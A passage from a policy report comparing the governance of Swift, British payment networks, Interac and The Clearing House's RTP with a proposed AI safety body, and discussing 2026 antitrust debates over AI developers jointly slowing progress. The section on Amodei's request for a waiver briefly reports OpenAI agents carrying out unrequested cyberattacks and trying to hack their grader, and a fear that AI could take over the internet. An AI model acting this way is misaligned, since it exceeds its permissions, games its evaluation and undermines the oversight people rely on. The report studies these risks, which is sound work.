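| Directors | Discussions with the board | The National Bank can have them replaced or appoint temporary ones |
| Fines | None | Up to 10 percent of annual turnover, or three times the gain from the violation if that is more |
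| Stopping the service | No power | The National Bank can suspend all or part of it |

The basic maximum fine would be €100 million on turnover of €1 billion. The text also requires Swift to publish non-discriminatory criteria for access, keep them no stricter than necessary and give written reasons when it refuses an applicant. These requirements go beyond what Swift promised in 1997 because the National Bank can enforce them.

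The text was due to take effect on January 1, 2026, but most of it applies only after the National Bank designates a provider, with at least six months' notice. The National Bank expected to designate Swift in 2026.

Belgium alone holds these powers. The National Bank has to consult the cooperating central banks before it issues general rules, but their agreements with it are not binding. The Federal Reserve can still only try to persuade Swift or the National Bank to act.

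The law also separated Swift's managers from a supervisory board. Swift (2026) announced a 15-member board in October. The committee text requires at least a third of the board, including the chair, to be independent, which would mean at least five members. Swift's *Supervisory Board Nominations* described three independent directors alongside others who represent part of the membership. Some of the others presumably also count as independent under the law's fairly loose definition. For instance, it can include an employee of a company linked to Swift if the job is neither commercial nor concerned with payments.

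### The theft from Bangladesh Bank

In February 2016, hackers broke into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and used its Swift credentials to send 35 payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh Bank kept dollars. The orders totaled about $951 million, and the New York bank carried out five, worth $101 million.

Of that, $20 million went to Sri Lanka, where a bank became suspicious because "foundation" was misspelled in the recipient's name. Bangladesh got this money back. The other $81 million went to accounts in Manila and then mostly into casinos, and Bangladesh had recovered about $15 million of it by the end of the year. The United States later charged a North Korean programmer over the attack.

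The hackers had sent the orders just before the weekend in Bangladesh, and their software stopped the printer that normally recorded Swift messages. By the time staff in Dhaka understood what had happened, it was the weekend in New York, and the following Monday was a holiday in Manila. Luck limited the loss, because many of the orders named a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, and "Jupiter" matched a name on a US sanctions list, which made the New York bank look more closely.

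The hackers broke into computers at Bangladesh's central bank, not Swift's own network. Bangladeshi police said the bank had no firewall and used cheap second-hand equipment, while officials also accused Swift's technicians of leaving weaknesses when they connected a new system. Swift denied this. Whoever was right, the overseers' expectations concentrated on Swift's systems rather than its customers' computers, where the theft began. The New York bank that paid out the money was one of the overseers' representatives.

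Thieves had already used Swift messages in January 2015 to take about $12 million from Banco del Austro in Ecuador. Swift learned of this theft only after the Bangladesh one, because neither Banco del Austro nor Wells Fargo, which had paid out the money, had reported it. Other banks therefore missed a warning that might have led them to check their own systems.

### Letting banks see each other's security

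Swift announced its Customer Security Programme in May 2016. The first version had 16 mandatory controls and 11 recommended ones. For example, a bank had to separate its Swift computers from the rest of its network and require more than a password to log in. By 2024 there were 25 mandatory controls. Customers also have to tell Swift about suspected fraud so that it can warn other customers.

Every customer had to state by the end of 2017 whether it met the mandatory controls, and has had to do so again every year since. The statements go into a database, where a bank can ask to see those of the banks it deals with. The other bank can refuse, but a refusal is also informative. A bank that dislikes what it finds can question the other bank, check its payment orders more carefully or stop dealing with it.

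Swift added pressure from regulators. From 2018 it could report to their supervisors any customers that filed no attestation, and from 2019 it could also report those that admitted missing a mandatory control. Reporting is less useful when the customer is a central bank. Bangladesh Bank itself supervised the country's banks, so Swift would have had no obvious supervisor to report it to.

By the end of 2017, 89 percent of Swift's customers, which produced 99 percent of its traffic, had attested to their security. Swift had about 11,000 customers at the time, so roughly 1,200 institutions had not. The share of customers matters more here than the share of traffic, because thieves look for the weakest bank, however little traffic it sends. A year later, 94 percent of customers had attested.

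These figures count every customer that filed an attestation, including those that said they did not yet comply. A bank could also be wrong about its own controls, or lie. Since 2021 Swift has required an independent assessment to support each attestation, although the bank's own internal auditors can carry it out. They know the systems well, but their employer wants a good result.

It is hard to tell how much theft the programme prevented. Thieves took about $10 million from Banco de Chile in 2018, after the first attestations. Swift reported in 2019 that thieves were usually trying to move between $250,000 and $2 million at a time, down from tens of millions earlier. Large false orders may have become harder to get through, or thieves may only have learned to avoid attention. Comparing thefts at banks that met the controls early with thefts at similar banks that met them late would be more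 informative.

### Iran and Russia

Governments had found uses for Swift well before they began cutting banks off from it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury demanded records of Swift messages from the company's American data centre to trace terrorists' money, and Swift secretly complied. After newspapers revealed this in June 2006, the National Bank of Belgium's *Oversight of SWIFT* (2006) explained that the overseers' common interest was financial stability and that customers' privacy was a matter for other authorities. Swift later stopped storing messages between European banks in the United States.

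In early 2012 a US Senate committee approved a bill that threatened Swift and its directors with sanctions if it kept serving Iranian banks. The European Union then made it illegal to provide financial messaging services to the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and in March Swift disconnected about 30 banks. Swift's chief executive called this "an extraordinary and unprecedented step". Swift reconnected most of them in 2016, after Iran's nuclear agreement with the United States and other powers.

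The United States left that agreement in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. The European Union still supported the agreement and forbade European companies to obey those sanctions. Swift had to displease one side, and in November it suspended several Iranian banks again. It said it was protecting the stability of the financial system and did not mention the American threats. The decision is understandable, since sanctions could have cut Swift and its directors' banks off from the dollar, but it meant that a Belgian company followed American policy despite a European law meant to prevent that.

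The Russian case involved no such conflict. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union ordered Swift to disconnect seven Russian banks from March 12, and added three more in June, including Sberbank, the largest. The EU had at first spared Sberbank and Gazprombank because they handled payments for European energy imports. None of these banks had broken Swift's rules. European governments decided which banks to exclude, and when, based on what they wanted from Russia and what they still needed to buy from it.

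Even if these sanctions were justified, they harmed a network meant to include everyone. Russia had begun building its own messaging system in 2014, when Western politicians first proposed cutting off its banks. Retaliation can also hurt innocent customers. Euroclear, another Belgian company, holds securities for investors around the world. Filip Saffer, also of the National Bank, says in the same article as Versluys that after Euroclear froze Russian assets as the law required, Russia froze assets belonging to Euroclear's clients.

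Friendly governments also worry about depending on foreign networks. European banks founded the company behind Wero, a service that moves money directly between bank accounts, partly to reduce Europe's reliance on foreign card networks.

### Public oversight and foreign members in an AI body

SAFA could give public officials the kind of access that Swift's overseers had without waiting for Congress to act. It could sign an agreement with CAISI, and with similar institutes abroad, to show them its board papers, audit reports and incident reports. The institutes would not need to own any part of SAFA or sit on its board. But CAISI does not supervise AI developers as central banks supervise Swift's owners, so SAFA could ignore its advice more easily. The agreement should therefore require SAFA to publish any recommendation it rejects, with its reasons. It should also set a date for deciding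 whether persuasion is enough, so that the decision does not take 27 years, as it did with Swift.

The practice of letting members see each other's security status would need to be adapted. A bank checks another bank's attestation because it may have to act on that bank's messages, whereas AI developers seldom depend on each other's safeguards. Large customers and cloud companies that sell other developers' models have more reason to check. SAFA could show them which tests a developer had completed, which it had missed and who had checked the results. Letting each buyer decide separately whether to keep buying would carry less antitrust risk than a common rule against dealing with uncertified developers. SAFA should also report the share of developers that comply, not just their share of the market, because a small developer could release the most dangerous model.

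Foreign members would make SAFA more useful, since a dangerous model can come from any country, but they would also expose it to political pressure. The US government might press an American SAFA to expel Chinese developers during a trade dispute. Expulsion would do them little harm while certification was optional, but a great deal if large customers required it. SAFA would have to obey a lawful order, but its charter could allow expulsion only for breaking SAFA's own rules or under a binding legal order, so that an informal threat like the one Swift faced in 2012 would not be enough. Where the law allowed it, SAFA could keep sending safety warnings to a developer it had to expel, because that developer's models would still be in use.

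Foreign developers might still hesitate to join a body that only the American government could give orders to. Basing it in another country would not entirely solve this, as Swift discovered in 2018, and SAFA's largest members would still be American.

Governments would want SAFA's records as well, because detailed test results could show their intelligence agencies what unreleased models can do and how to get around their safeguards. SAFA could limit what a government could take from it by leaving the detailed results with each developer and its auditor, and keeping only the outcome and the auditor's reasons.

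## Britain and Canada: when authorities changed who governed

Belgium's law gave public officials power over Swift but left the banks as its owners. Canada and Britain changed who could run the networks their banks shared. In 1996, a Canadian competition case opened the Interac debit network to new members and changed its board. Britain relied on self-regulation until 2015, when a new regulator began work with the power to make banks sell their stakes.

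### Cruickshank's case against the banks

In 1998 the British government asked Don Cruickshank, a former telecoms regulator, to review competition in banking. He reported in March 2000 that the same few large banks controlled most of the country's payment networks and dominated banking for small businesses and households. The networks almost always reserved full membership for banks. Cheques and automated payments cleared slowly, and some customers paid up to six times what a cash withdrawal cost to provide.

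Cruickshank did not expect competition to fix this. People choose a payment network because everybody else uses it, so a new one struggles to start and an inefficient old one can survive for years. HM Treasury's *Opening up UK payments* (2013) added that banks might neglect a network they owned together because an improvement reaches all of them at once. If five banks each spend £20 million on faster transfers, none of them can use the result to take customers from the other four.

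Cruickshank proposed a regulator called PayCom, which would license every participant in a payment network. The government never created it. He blamed senior Treasury officials, according to The Independent's *Ex-Treasury chief Robson accused of 'suppressing' Cruickshank*. Ministers instead promised to give the Office of Fair Trading, the competition authority, new powers over payments. Hansard (2003), the record of Parliament, shows they were still promising this in February 2003. In March 2007 Britain got a new self-regulatory organization, the Payments Council.

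### The Payments Council and the plan to end cheques

The Payments Council's board had 15 votes, according to HM Treasury's *Setting the strategy for UK payments* (2012). The five largest members each appointed a director, medium-sized members elected three and small members elected three. The other four directors were independent and could block a decision if they all voted together, but never did. Two industry directors and two independent ones chose new independent directors, so the industry could presumably stop a candidate it disliked.

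The five largest banks also paid more than 80 percent of the budget, and the members decided project by project whether to provide extra money. The council's only way to punish a member that ignored its decisions was to expel it, so it worked by consensus. This let one large bank delay a project that would have helped everyone else.

This could be slow, as it was with Faster Payments, a service that moves money between accounts within hours. The Treasury and the Office of Fair Trading pressed the industry to build it in 2005, before the council existed. The industry expected to need two years, but the service opened in 2008 for only some kinds of payment, and customers did not get the full benefit until a legal deadline took effect in January 2012. The council also discussed a mobile payment service almost from the start, but did not decide to go ahead with it until December 2011.

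The Payments Council agreed much sooner to abolish cheques. In December 2009 its members voted to stop clearing them by October 31, 2018, and told MPs that this would save businesses £750 million and banks £200 million, according to Finextra's *UK MPs grill Payments Council on abolition of cheques*. People in Britain still made more than a billion cheque payments in 2010. Charities, small clubs and housebound people relied on cheques, and the council had not said what would replace them. Members probably agreed more easily on cheques because every large bank stood to save money, while a new service could help some banks more than others.

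The House of Commons Treasury Committee reopened an inquiry in April 2011 and received 1,200 letters and emails. On July 12 the council cancelled the plan. Its chairman, Richard North, said it had listened to more than 600 groups, according to the Sport and Recreation Alliance's *Alliance wins battle over cheques* (2011). The council had run forums for users before the inquiry, chaired by independent directors, but it did not change course until Parliament took up customers' complaint. The Association of Corporate Treasurers (2012), whose members sat on one of them, thought the forums were ineffective and should be able to set their own agendas.

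The committee wanted any two of the four independent directors to be able to veto a decision, according to UK Parliament's *Payments Council must not have power to abolish cheques* (2011). A veto would have stopped the cheque plan only if at least two of them had opposed it, and it would have done nothing about the delays. John Hardy, a former chief executive of the cash machine network LINK, pointed out that a veto can stop banks from acting but cannot make them act. In *HM Treasury Consultation on Setting the Strategy for UK Payments* (2012), he proposed a "super vote" that would let the independent directors order the industry to act. Banks that disagreed would not have to join or pay, but they could not hold up the others.

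### The Payment Systems Regulator

In 2012 the government still preferred a mild reform, a public board that would recommend a strategy and leave the industry to carry it out. The Royal Bank of Scotland was willing to start a similar board voluntarily and immediately, according to *Setting strategy UK payments responses R to Z*. After reading the responses, the government decided that only a regulator like those for gas and water would be enough.

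The Payment Systems Regulator opened in 2015 as a subsidiary of the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how financial firms treat customers. The new regulator could change a network's rules, set prices, order a network to admit a company and fine those that disobeyed. With the Treasury's consent, it could make banks sell their shares in a network, although the banks could appeal. The Bank of England could stop any measure that threatened financial stability.

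The Payment Systems Regulator first proposed opening up the ownership and governance of the networks. It required the companies that ran the bank-transfer systems to represent users' interests in board decisions and to publish the minutes. It also barred anyone from being a director of both a payment system and the company that supplied its technology. In 2017 the large banks sold most of that company, VocaLink, to MasterCard, while the regulator was considering whether to make them sell.

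The regulator also set up the Payments Strategy Forum, a group of 24 people from across the industry and its customers, to plan future systems. The Forum's *A Payments Strategy for the 21st Century* called for a simplified payments platform. The group also recommended merging the companies behind Faster Payments, cheques and Bacs, the system for direct debits and wages. According to *Anticipated merger of Bacs Payment Schemes*, the three companies already had separate boards with independent directors. They merged in 2018 into a body now called Pay.UK, where independent directors hold a majority on the board.

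The new governance did not produce the new platform. By November 2025 Britain was starting on another design, and had divided the work among four bodies. The Payments Vision Delivery Committee's *Strategy for Future Retail Payments Infrastructure* (2025) sets out who does what:

| Body | Who leads it | Its job |
|---|---|---|
| Payments Vision Delivery Committee | The Treasury, with the Bank of England and two regulators | Sets the strategy |
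| Retail Payments Infrastructure Board | The Bank of England, with industry and user representatives | Designs the new systems |
| Delivery Company | The industry, which owns it | Buys and pays for them |
| Pay.UK | Its own board | Runs the existing systems |

The strategy also keeps cheques, because banks still process millions of them a year and many vulnerable people and some businesses rely on them.

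This arrangement has its own delays. *How ministers got fed up with the Bank of England's payments plan* (Norman, 2026) reports that the Treasury announced plans in August 2026 to give the Bank a secondary objective of innovation, and that people in the industry thought the Treasury had lost patience with the Bank's progress. The government also plans to move most of the Payment Systems Regulator's work into the Financial Conduct Authority, because some companies have to deal with three regulators. Parliament had not passed the necessary law by November 26, so the Payment Systems Regulator kept its powers, according to *UK Regulators Leave MoU Unchanged as Planned PSR Consolidation Awaits Primary Legislation* (EconoTimes, 2026).

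### Interac opens its membership

Five Canadian financial institutions founded Interac in 1984 so that customers of each could use the others' cash machines. By the mid-1990s it had nine "charter members" and also carried debit card payments in shops across the country. Only charter members could connect to it directly, and they controlled the board. Other banks and credit unions had to connect through a charter member, usually a competitor. Companies that did not take deposits could not join.

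In December 1995 the head of Canada's competition authority accused Interac's charter members of jointly abusing a dominant position. The members negotiated a settlement, and the Competition Tribunal made it a binding order in June 1996. The order let other companies join Interac and connect directly if they met its technical requirements, although only deposit-taking institutions could issue cards. It also gave newer kinds of members a place on the board, limited Interac to fees that covered its costs, and let the owners of cash machines charge customers for using them.

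Independent companies then put thousands of cash machines in shops and bars. Cash became easier to find, but people often paid a fee that they would not have paid at their own bank's branch. Debit payments also kept growing, and Canadians became some of the world's heaviest users of debit cards.

The order was less well suited to a network that needed to raise money for new services. The banks used a separate company, Acxsys, for newer services such as sending money by email. When Visa and MasterCard prepared to enter the Canadian debit market, Interac asked to become a profit-making company so it could respond faster. The competition authority refused to support this in 2010 because it thought the order's safeguards were still necessary. In 2013, it accepted a narrower change to Interac's governance. Interac and Acxsys merged in 2018 to form Interac Corp., which financial institutions still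 own.

### Stability, access and investment

Awrey and colleagues argue that a network's designers can generally control only two of stability, access and investment, because each pair of goals conflicts. Safety rules costly enough to keep small companies out also protect established ones from pressure to improve. Open access brings in new investors, but they may build competing systems that waste money or fail. Private owners will pay for a network if they can keep others from sharing the benefits, so a government that wants open access may have to fund the network.

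Canada before 1996 fits this well. The founders built a reliable national network but kept other companies from using it on equal terms. Britain after 2015 also fits, with a different pair. Its systems stayed reliable and access widened. In 2018 the money-transfer company Wise became the first non-bank to connect directly to Faster Payments. But nobody built the replacement that the regulator's group had recommended.

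The other two periods are harder to explain. Under the Payments Council, Britain had stable systems but did badly on both access and investment. This is consistent with the argument that a network can achieve at most two of the three goals, but it means that giving up one does not guarantee the other two. In the years after Interac's order, Canada seems to have had all three. Newcomers paid for their own cash machines and card terminals and connected them to the existing network, so access brought in investment. The conflict returned when the shared part of the network needed money, because its owners could not profit from improving it.

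Awrey and colleagues' argument is therefore useful for predicting where trouble will appear, but it is hard to disprove. Almost every payment network is weak on at least one of the three, and its critics can always call that weakness a trade-off for the other two.

Defenders of member control can fairly reply that the banks paid for these networks when nobody else would, and that the networks worked. Even HM Treasury, which thought self-regulation had failed, found that British payment systems had performed well throughout the financial crisis. Ashton and Boyes (2002) argued in *Cruickshank's recommendations as to the future of the UK payment systems* that Cruickshank's proposals might underestimate the importance of safety. When the government proposed forced sales in 2013, some charities, technology companies and smaller banks, as well as large banks, saw advantages in the existing ownership.

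The reply is stronger on money than on reliability. The Bank of England supervised the most important British systems, so the banks were not solely responsible for how well those systems worked, and the systems did not become unreliable once independent directors had more power. Interac's best-known failure, in July 2022, was caused by an outage in a telephone company's network, not by a newcomer. But Britain still needed the banks' money. Its 2025 plan for new infrastructure took the design away from the industry but asked the industry to own and fund the company that would deliver it.

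### Independent directors at an AI body

SAFA would be much cheaper to build than a payment network, since its main costs would be staff, tests and computing power. Its members would therefore have less reason to demand control in return for their money. They could commit money for several years at a time, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest, so that no developer could cut off a project's funding because it disliked the project. Larger developers could pay more than small ones for the same tests, because a strict test at a flat price would create the conflict between safety and access that Awrey and colleagues describe.

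The Payments Council had four independent directors out of 15, too few to pass anything without industry votes. A bare majority would also be fragile. If SAFA had seven independent directors and six from developers, the absence of one independent could produce a tie. With eight independent directors and five from developers, the independents would still win if two were absent or one sided with the industry. That margin of three is in line with Thomas's proposal and slightly larger than the one on FINRA's board.

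The independent directors would need the power to block changes and the power to force them, because an industry body can do harm by acting or by doing nothing. They should be able to block a change that saves developers money but leaves other people worse off, such as dropping an expensive test, much as the Payments Council's independents could have blocked the cheque plan. Delay is probably the greater danger for SAFA, since the public won't complain about a test that doesn't exist. Hardy's super vote would help by letting a majority of the independent directors order SAFA's staff to write a test by a certain date and then adopt it, even if every developer voted against it. Hardy would have let banks opt out of such projects, but a safety test would be much less useful if developers could opt out.

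Choosing these directors is hard because many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer and own its shares. SAFA could appoint former employees who had sold their shares and left several years earlier. It should not give the industry half the votes on appointments, as the Payments Council did. Thomas's plan has a similar weakness, since a new independent governor would need the support of most industry governors. Developers could comment on candidates but not reject them. The founders will have to choose the first board, and could ask universities and public testing institutes for nominations.

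### A hearing for people outside the membership

SAFA could consult hundreds of groups, as the Payments Council did, and still ignore them. A user council would have more influence if it had its own small budget, chose its own subjects and could put a proposal on the board's agenda. Its members could include hospitals, software companies, security researchers and developers of open-weight models, whose interests often conflict. Even if only a third of them asked for a new test or objected to a planned change, the board would have to vote on it within 60 days and publish its reasons.

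Before weakening or dropping a rule, SAFA should also publish an estimate of who would save money and who would bear more risk. The Payments Council voted on cheques before it worked out the alternatives. An estimate would have shown the board which customers had no other way to pay before 1,200 of them wrote to Parliament, though it would not have settled whether cheques were worth keeping.

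## Antitrust permission for competitors to cooperate

The Clearing House is the bank-owned company that runs one of the two American ACH systems. In October 2016, before building RTP, a network that would move money between accounts at different banks almost instantly, at any hour, it requested a business review letter from the Justice Department. The department replied in September 2017 that it did not intend to bring an antitrust suit. In 2026 the leading AI developers disagreed about whether they needed this kind of permission, or something stronger, to cooperate on safety.

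### The RTP letter

A company that wants a business review letter describes its plan to the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. The department publishes the request and its reply, and later publishes any supporting documents it has not agreed to keep confidential.

*The Clearing House Payments Company LLC Business Review Request* (Finch, 2017), written by the division's acting head, takes its facts about RTP mainly from the applicant, The Clearing House. Twenty-four of the country's largest banks owned the company, and their senior executives filled both of its boards. Together, these banks held about 60 percent of US deposits. The company and the Federal Reserve were the only operators of US wire transfer systems. Another network controlled by the same banks could have become a way to shut out smaller banks or agree on prices.

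The Clearing House had designed RTP to avoid both problems. Any federally insured bank could join, whether or not it was an owner, and could connect directly or through a technology company. Non-bank services such as PayPal could use RTP by working with a bank and posting a bond. Banks would pay a cost-based network fee for each payment, with no volume discount. The owners would receive no share of this fee and no dividends.

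A separate fee looked more like interchange. RTP lets a company send a bill through its bank, and the customer can pay it at once. If an electricity company's customer pays a bill this way, the company's bank pays the customer's bank a fixed fee, say 10 cents. There is no fee if the customer pays by check. The Clearing House thought the fee would encourage banks to make electronic bills easier to use.

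A panel of two or three outside economists, not the owner banks, would set this fee. The Clearing House's chief executive could send their figure back with specific objections but could not overrule them. Managers and lawyers would choose the economists without the directors' involvement, and could dismiss them only for misconduct or failing to do the work. Companies could add the fee to a customer's bill or offer a discount for paying another way.

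The Clearing House also promised to stay out of what each bank offered or charged its customers. It told the department that its antitrust policies would stop banks from using RTP to coordinate on either. Finch accepted this assurance without describing how the policies worked.

The department applied the rule of reason. A bank that let a customer spend incoming money before settlement risked never receiving it from the other bank, and RTP removed that risk by settling each payment immediately. RTP also gave banks another choice, since they could keep using every older system. By contrast, National BankAmericard, whose plan the department had refused to clear in 1975, had wanted to limit its members' choices. The department also considered whether a few of the 24 banks could have built a similar network themselves, but thought this unlikely.

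The letter gave The Clearing House limited protection. American Banker's *Justice Department gives big banks green light on real-time payments* warned that it was not a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The letter stated only what the department intended at the time, and the department could still sue if RTP turned out to harm competition. Finch noted that The Clearing House could change its rules whenever it liked and had complete discretion over enforcing them. The letter also could not stop customers, competitors or states from suing.

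The Justice Department took more than eleven months to answer The Clearing House's request for a business review letter, counting from the date on the request (Taffet 2016, *The Clearing House Payment Company LLC's Request for Business Review Letter*). The department has no deadline, and companies often skip the procedure because it is slow, according to a former official in American Banker's *Big Banks Seek DOJ's Blessing for Real-Time Payment System*.

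### Amodei's request for a waiver

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on developers to slow down together, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that a more capable group could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

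He wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He did not propose that developers stop training models. Anthropic would admit outside evaluators whatever its competitors did. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

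Amodei acknowledged that some agreements among developers would be "legally challenging". He asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Officials would not have to take part in them. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day that he welcomed consistent federal safety requirements, but said developers could begin work without waiting for an exemption or a law.

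They may both be right. Existing law probably allows developers to agree on how to test models, but agreeing on a common limit on the rate of progress is much riskier legally.

Fear of antitrust law has already discouraged less ambitious cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes distillation, in which one developer trains its model on the answers of another's. American developers accuse Chinese companies of distilling their models on a large scale, and each American developer sees only part of the evidence. But Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

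Some of the uncertainty dates from late 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They later asked for public comments on replacement guidelines. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a paper from November 2025, cites Anthropic's call for official guidance on safety cooperation, which the company made well before it proposed a slowdown.

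Others distrust the request. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption letting them agree to limit development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible, since a developer might accept limits set by regulators or by agreement with competitors. His doubts still matter because the FTC would help write any new guidance. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), a critique from the anti-monopoly group Open Markets, calls the request for an exemption a "ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks in the meantime.

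The suspicion has some basis. A joint slowdown could save every developer money on computing power without losing them customers, who would have no better alternative. That is a good reason to be strict about slowdowns, but a weak reason to discourage companies from warning each other about attacks.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports antitrust experts' views on whether competitors need special protection to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption, but many thought guidance would help, and some suggested business review letters if the Justice Department could answer promptly. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition. Another objected to letting antitrust agencies weigh safety against competition, because they lack the expertise and might later have to weigh every other political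 goal too.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four paying subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on September 18 in federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development, and did so largely on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's proposals. They argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

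Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's about needing a waiver and Altman's about not waiting for one. Asking for a waiver may have weakened their position, since the plaintiffs can use the request to argue that the companies knew the risk.

The plaintiffs still have to show that there was an agreement and that subscribers lost something. Executives who publicly support the same idea have not necessarily promised each other anything, and since a 2007 Supreme Court ruling plaintiffs have had to allege more than similar behaviour by competitors. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had taken first steps on its own towards the rules he was proposing for the whole industry. A developer can restrain itself without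 permission, but the plaintiffs could try to present these steps as Anthropic keeping its side of a bargain.

The subscribers suing the AI companies do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Regulation would also be the safest way for the companies to slow down. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that obeying a law is not a conspiracy, so a statute requiring a pause would remove most of the antitrust problem. Amodei's November essay moved in that direction by proposing legislation to limit how fast AI could improve itself. By early December there was no public report of a ruling in the subscribers' case.

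### The Schiff–Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced an antitrust exemption on July 23, before Amodei asked for one. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect companies that share information about certain AI security risks or help each other address them. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI to reduce those risks. Before starting a joint delay, they would have to tell the Justice Department in writing which risk concerned them and what they planned to restrict.

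The bill covers six risks:

- theft or misuse of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- loss of people's ability to oversee AI or shut it down
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
- break-ins that create one of them or benefit one of the four countries

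Companies would only have to notify the department and would not need its approval, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay. The department could ask a court to stop a delay, even if the companies had acted in good faith, by showing that it would probably increase the risks overall. For example, a delay might let a less careful foreign developer take the lead. The notice would stay secret, so customers might never learn about an agreement they could challenge.

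In court, the companies would have to show that they had probably acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. This could be difficult for a developer that had fallen behind, because a joint delay would help it catch up whatever its motives, so its lawyers might still advise against joining.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists price fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets as conduct that would stay illegal. However, the bill's text expressly prohibits them only in the exchange of information. Suppose one developer agrees to delay its model for writing software while another agrees to delay its model for biology, each citing a real danger. The agreement would reduce some risks but also divide a market between them. A court might find that it had more than one purpose, but the bill's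 sponsors could avoid that dispute by extending the prohibition to agreements to delay models.

Representative Bob Latta had offered a similar amendment in the House in June (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). It protected companies that exchanged information or help to coordinate a delay, whereas the Senate bill expressly protects the agreement itself. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design* lists the Schiff–Banks bill as waiting in the Senate Judiciary Committee.

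The bill follows a precedent from cybersecurity. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks. Companies remained nervous, and 20 months later Congress passed a law that protected them. The article in Just Security argues that AI needs a law too, because the agencies cannot promise that private plaintiffs or states won't sue. The people who wrote it have a stake in the question, since they had developed their own proposal and advised the bill's sponsors. But the RTP letter supports their argument, because it also left open the possibility of such suits.

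### Comparing the legal routes

| Route | What it covers | Who supervises | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special protection | Any agreement a court finds reasonable | Courts, once somebody sues | Triple damages and years of litigation |
| Business review letter | The plan as the applicant described it | The Justice Department, which can still sue later | Private and state lawsuits; a long wait |
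| Joint research and standards statutes | Qualifying research ventures and standards bodies | Agencies receive a notice; courts decide | Lawsuits for ordinary damages; standards bodies' members are unprotected |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Actions under an agreement the government sponsors for national defense | The sponsoring agency, the attorney general and the FTC | The government refuses, or a company goes beyond the agreement |
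| The Schiff–Banks exemption | Information sharing and notified delays that address the six risks | The Justice Department receives notice of delays; courts decide | Congress does not pass it, or a company cannot prove its purpose |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the antitrust agencies about a venture also owe plaintiffs only their actual losses, instead of three times as much. Suppose subscribers proved that a joint research project had cost 10 million of them $2 a month for six months, or $120 million in total. Developers that had notified the agencies would owe roughly that amount instead of $360 million.

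Notification suits a formal project better than an urgent call between two companies' researchers, as Just Security points out. Congress extended similar protection to standards bodies in 2004, but only to those that are open, balance different interests and offer appeals. The protection covers the body, not the companies that take part in it. SAFA might not qualify if its three founders controlled it, and even if it did, plaintiffs could still seek triple damages from the founders. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead suggested Congress could amend existing laws to protect safety work.

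Thomas ultimately wants a statute, but suggests that before Congress acts, the president could use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to set up an early version of an industry body for AI. The Act lets the president sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies, which they can use as a defense against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no less restrictive agreement would achieve the purpose. The government used the Act this way in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. Such an agreement would give AI developers more protection than a letter, but the White House wanted them to agree on standards before it did more.

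Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that developers already have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests. He notes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the existing routes offer different amounts of protection and oversight. How much a developer needs depends on what it wants to agree on with its competitors.

### Four agreements, from safest to riskiest

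**Sharing threat information** carries little antitrust risk if developers limit it to technical evidence, such as suspicious account activity and network addresses, and leave out prices and release plans. Each developer should decide for itself whether to close a suspicious account, because a joint decision to refuse a customer could be a boycott.

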